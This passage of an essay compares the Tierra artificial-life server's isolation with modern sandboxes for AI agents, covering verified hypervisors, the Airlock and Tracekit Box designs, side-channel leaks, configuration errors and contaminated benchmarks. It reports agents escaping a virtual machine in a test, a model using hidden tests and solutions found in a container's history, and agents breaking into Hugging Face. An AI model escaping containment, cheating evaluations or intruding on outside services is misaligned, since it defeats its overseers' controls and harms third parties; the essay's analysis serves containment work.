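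*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports a test that fits this order. A model told to escape a general-purpose hardware virtual machine did so, but it did not escape Firecracker in the time it had. This was one security company's trial on one machine, so it is weak evidence of how long either kind of virtual machine would usually contain a model.

The ranking also ignores network connections that people open on purpose. A plain container with no network access may protect other internet users better than the best hypervisor with an open connection.

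### The reply that modern isolation is better engineered

A handful of people wrote Ray's Tierra server as research software. Cloud companies rely on hypervisors to keep paying customers apart, and attackers have been testing them for many years, so it may seem unfair to compare today's sandboxes with Tierra.

The best example for this reply is a new component of Amazon's cloud hypervisor. Saidi, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, gives the company's own account in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Amazon moved the code that keeps hardware virtual machines apart into this small component, wrote it in Rust, a language that rules out many memory faults, and proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, all checked by computer. Among other things, the proofs show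 that operations on one hardware virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged.

Ray had no such proof, only a design and some tests. A proof covers every case within its scope, including those that nobody thought to try. But Amazon's proofs assume that the compiler and the processor work correctly, and they don't yet cover the management of devices or of the interrupt controller. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

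Even a complete proof of this kind would establish only that one hardware virtual machine can't read or change another's memory. It wouldn't cover most of what went wrong in 2026. If the owner gives an agent a network connection and an access key, the agent can misuse both without making the proof false.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It assumes that the agent will take over its own hardware virtual machine, including the kernel, so it puts the software that decides what the agent may do into a second hardware virtual machine. The processor keeps this second machine separate from both the agent's machine and the host. The agent's files and messages can leave only through the second machine, which checks each request against the user's rules, supplies passwords where the rules allow, and keeps the log. An agent in full control of its own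 machine still could not change the rules, read the passwords or alter the log.

This is close to the design of Network Tierra, where one trusted program carried every message and the organisms could only make requests. But Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly assume that the trusted side correctly handles whatever the agent sends it, whereas Ray's argument relied on this assumption without stating it. The assumption is a large one because their trusted side includes a whole kernel as well as the services for files and messages. They also exclude misuse of services that the rules permit.

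The evaluation consisted of an analysis on paper and tests of whether the prototype worked and how fast it ran. The tests used a development board that only approximates the intended hardware, and network throughput fell by half or more. How the design would fare against a capable agent is still unknown.

Modern isolation is clearly better than that of Tierra's server, and the best of it is much better. Its task is also harder, because it must contain models that can read source code and look for mistakes in it, rather than random mutants.

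### What the code can find out

Tierra's organisms could evolve to respond to the numbers TPing returned, but they didn't understand what a network was. A language model can guess how people have set up its surroundings and run a command to check.

An agent can also find things that people forgot to remove from its container. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, noticed this while experimenting with Hyperagents. For one kind of coding task, the container held the project's saved history, which included the hidden tests and a correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes found and used them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same flaw. The original researchers had used older models on such tasks, and those models may never have searched the history. The Hyperagents researchers confirmed the problem and the fix.

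This was an evaluation exploit, and nothing left the container. But it means that the same sandbox may be good enough for one model and not for the next. Ray started each run from much the same ancestor, so he had less reason to expect such sudden improvement.

Information can also leak in ways that rules about files and messages don't cover. Abdollahi and colleagues can't rule out leaks through competition for shared resources, where one program infers what another is doing from its own slowdown. TPing's speed readings were a leak of this kind.

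Ray could also rely on the fact that leaving the soup brought an organism no offspring. In an open-ended AI system, whether leaving would help an agent depends on where the researchers keep the answers. Ganesan's rule of keeping hidden data and scoring programs out of the agents' sandboxes is sensible, but it also puts anything an agent could use to cheat outside the sandbox. If an agent got out and scored higher as a result, selection would favour its descendants. The lack of a reward is also weaker protection than it was for Tierra. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July even though doing so could not have raised their scores.

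### What people take out of the sandbox

Today's agents need to reach a few services while they work, and people want to take the results away and use them.

Good engineering can control the requests. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's hardware virtual machine holds only a placeholder for each password. Software on the host substitutes the real password when a request goes to an approved address, and removes it from the reply. The agent's file changes leave the virtual machine one at a time, each after a decision to release it, and the system keeps a record that an outsider can verify. These controls establish what left and where it went, but somebody still has to read or test the new code to find out whether it is safe to run.

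Shimomura's warning about engineered organisms is more useful for today's sandboxes than Ray's argument, because it did not depend on anything escaping. Roesner and Kohno found that contaminated benchmarks can affect later generations of self-modifying agents, sometimes even after the agents return to clean benchmarks.

Ray had counted on selection to remove engineered organisms, and mutation would have damaged any part that selection ignored. Both protections are weaker for self-modifying agents. Selection won't remove a bad habit that raises the score on a contaminated benchmark. Once the benchmark is cleaned, the habit may no longer affect the score, and because agents copy their code without random errors, it can remain until somebody notices it or a later rewrite happens to delete it. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the researchers themselves bring in the benchmark and later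 take out the finished agent.

### Who chooses the settings?

Ray's group built most of Tierra's restrictions into the server and the language. A volunteer who mistyped a line in the address file could crash the server, but no setting could have let organisms open files.

Modern sandboxes need settings because agents do different jobs. One agent needs a package service, another needs a folder of data, and each exception can be set up wrongly. Anthropic and Irregular made this kind of mistake when each misunderstood what the other had set up. Better isolation doesn't remove this risk. Abdollahi and colleagues have to trust the user to choose the right rules, and their design would enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones.

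*SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents don't run a sandbox at all. In that case the agent writes the ten-line Python program directly on the user's laptop, so nobody has to copy it there.
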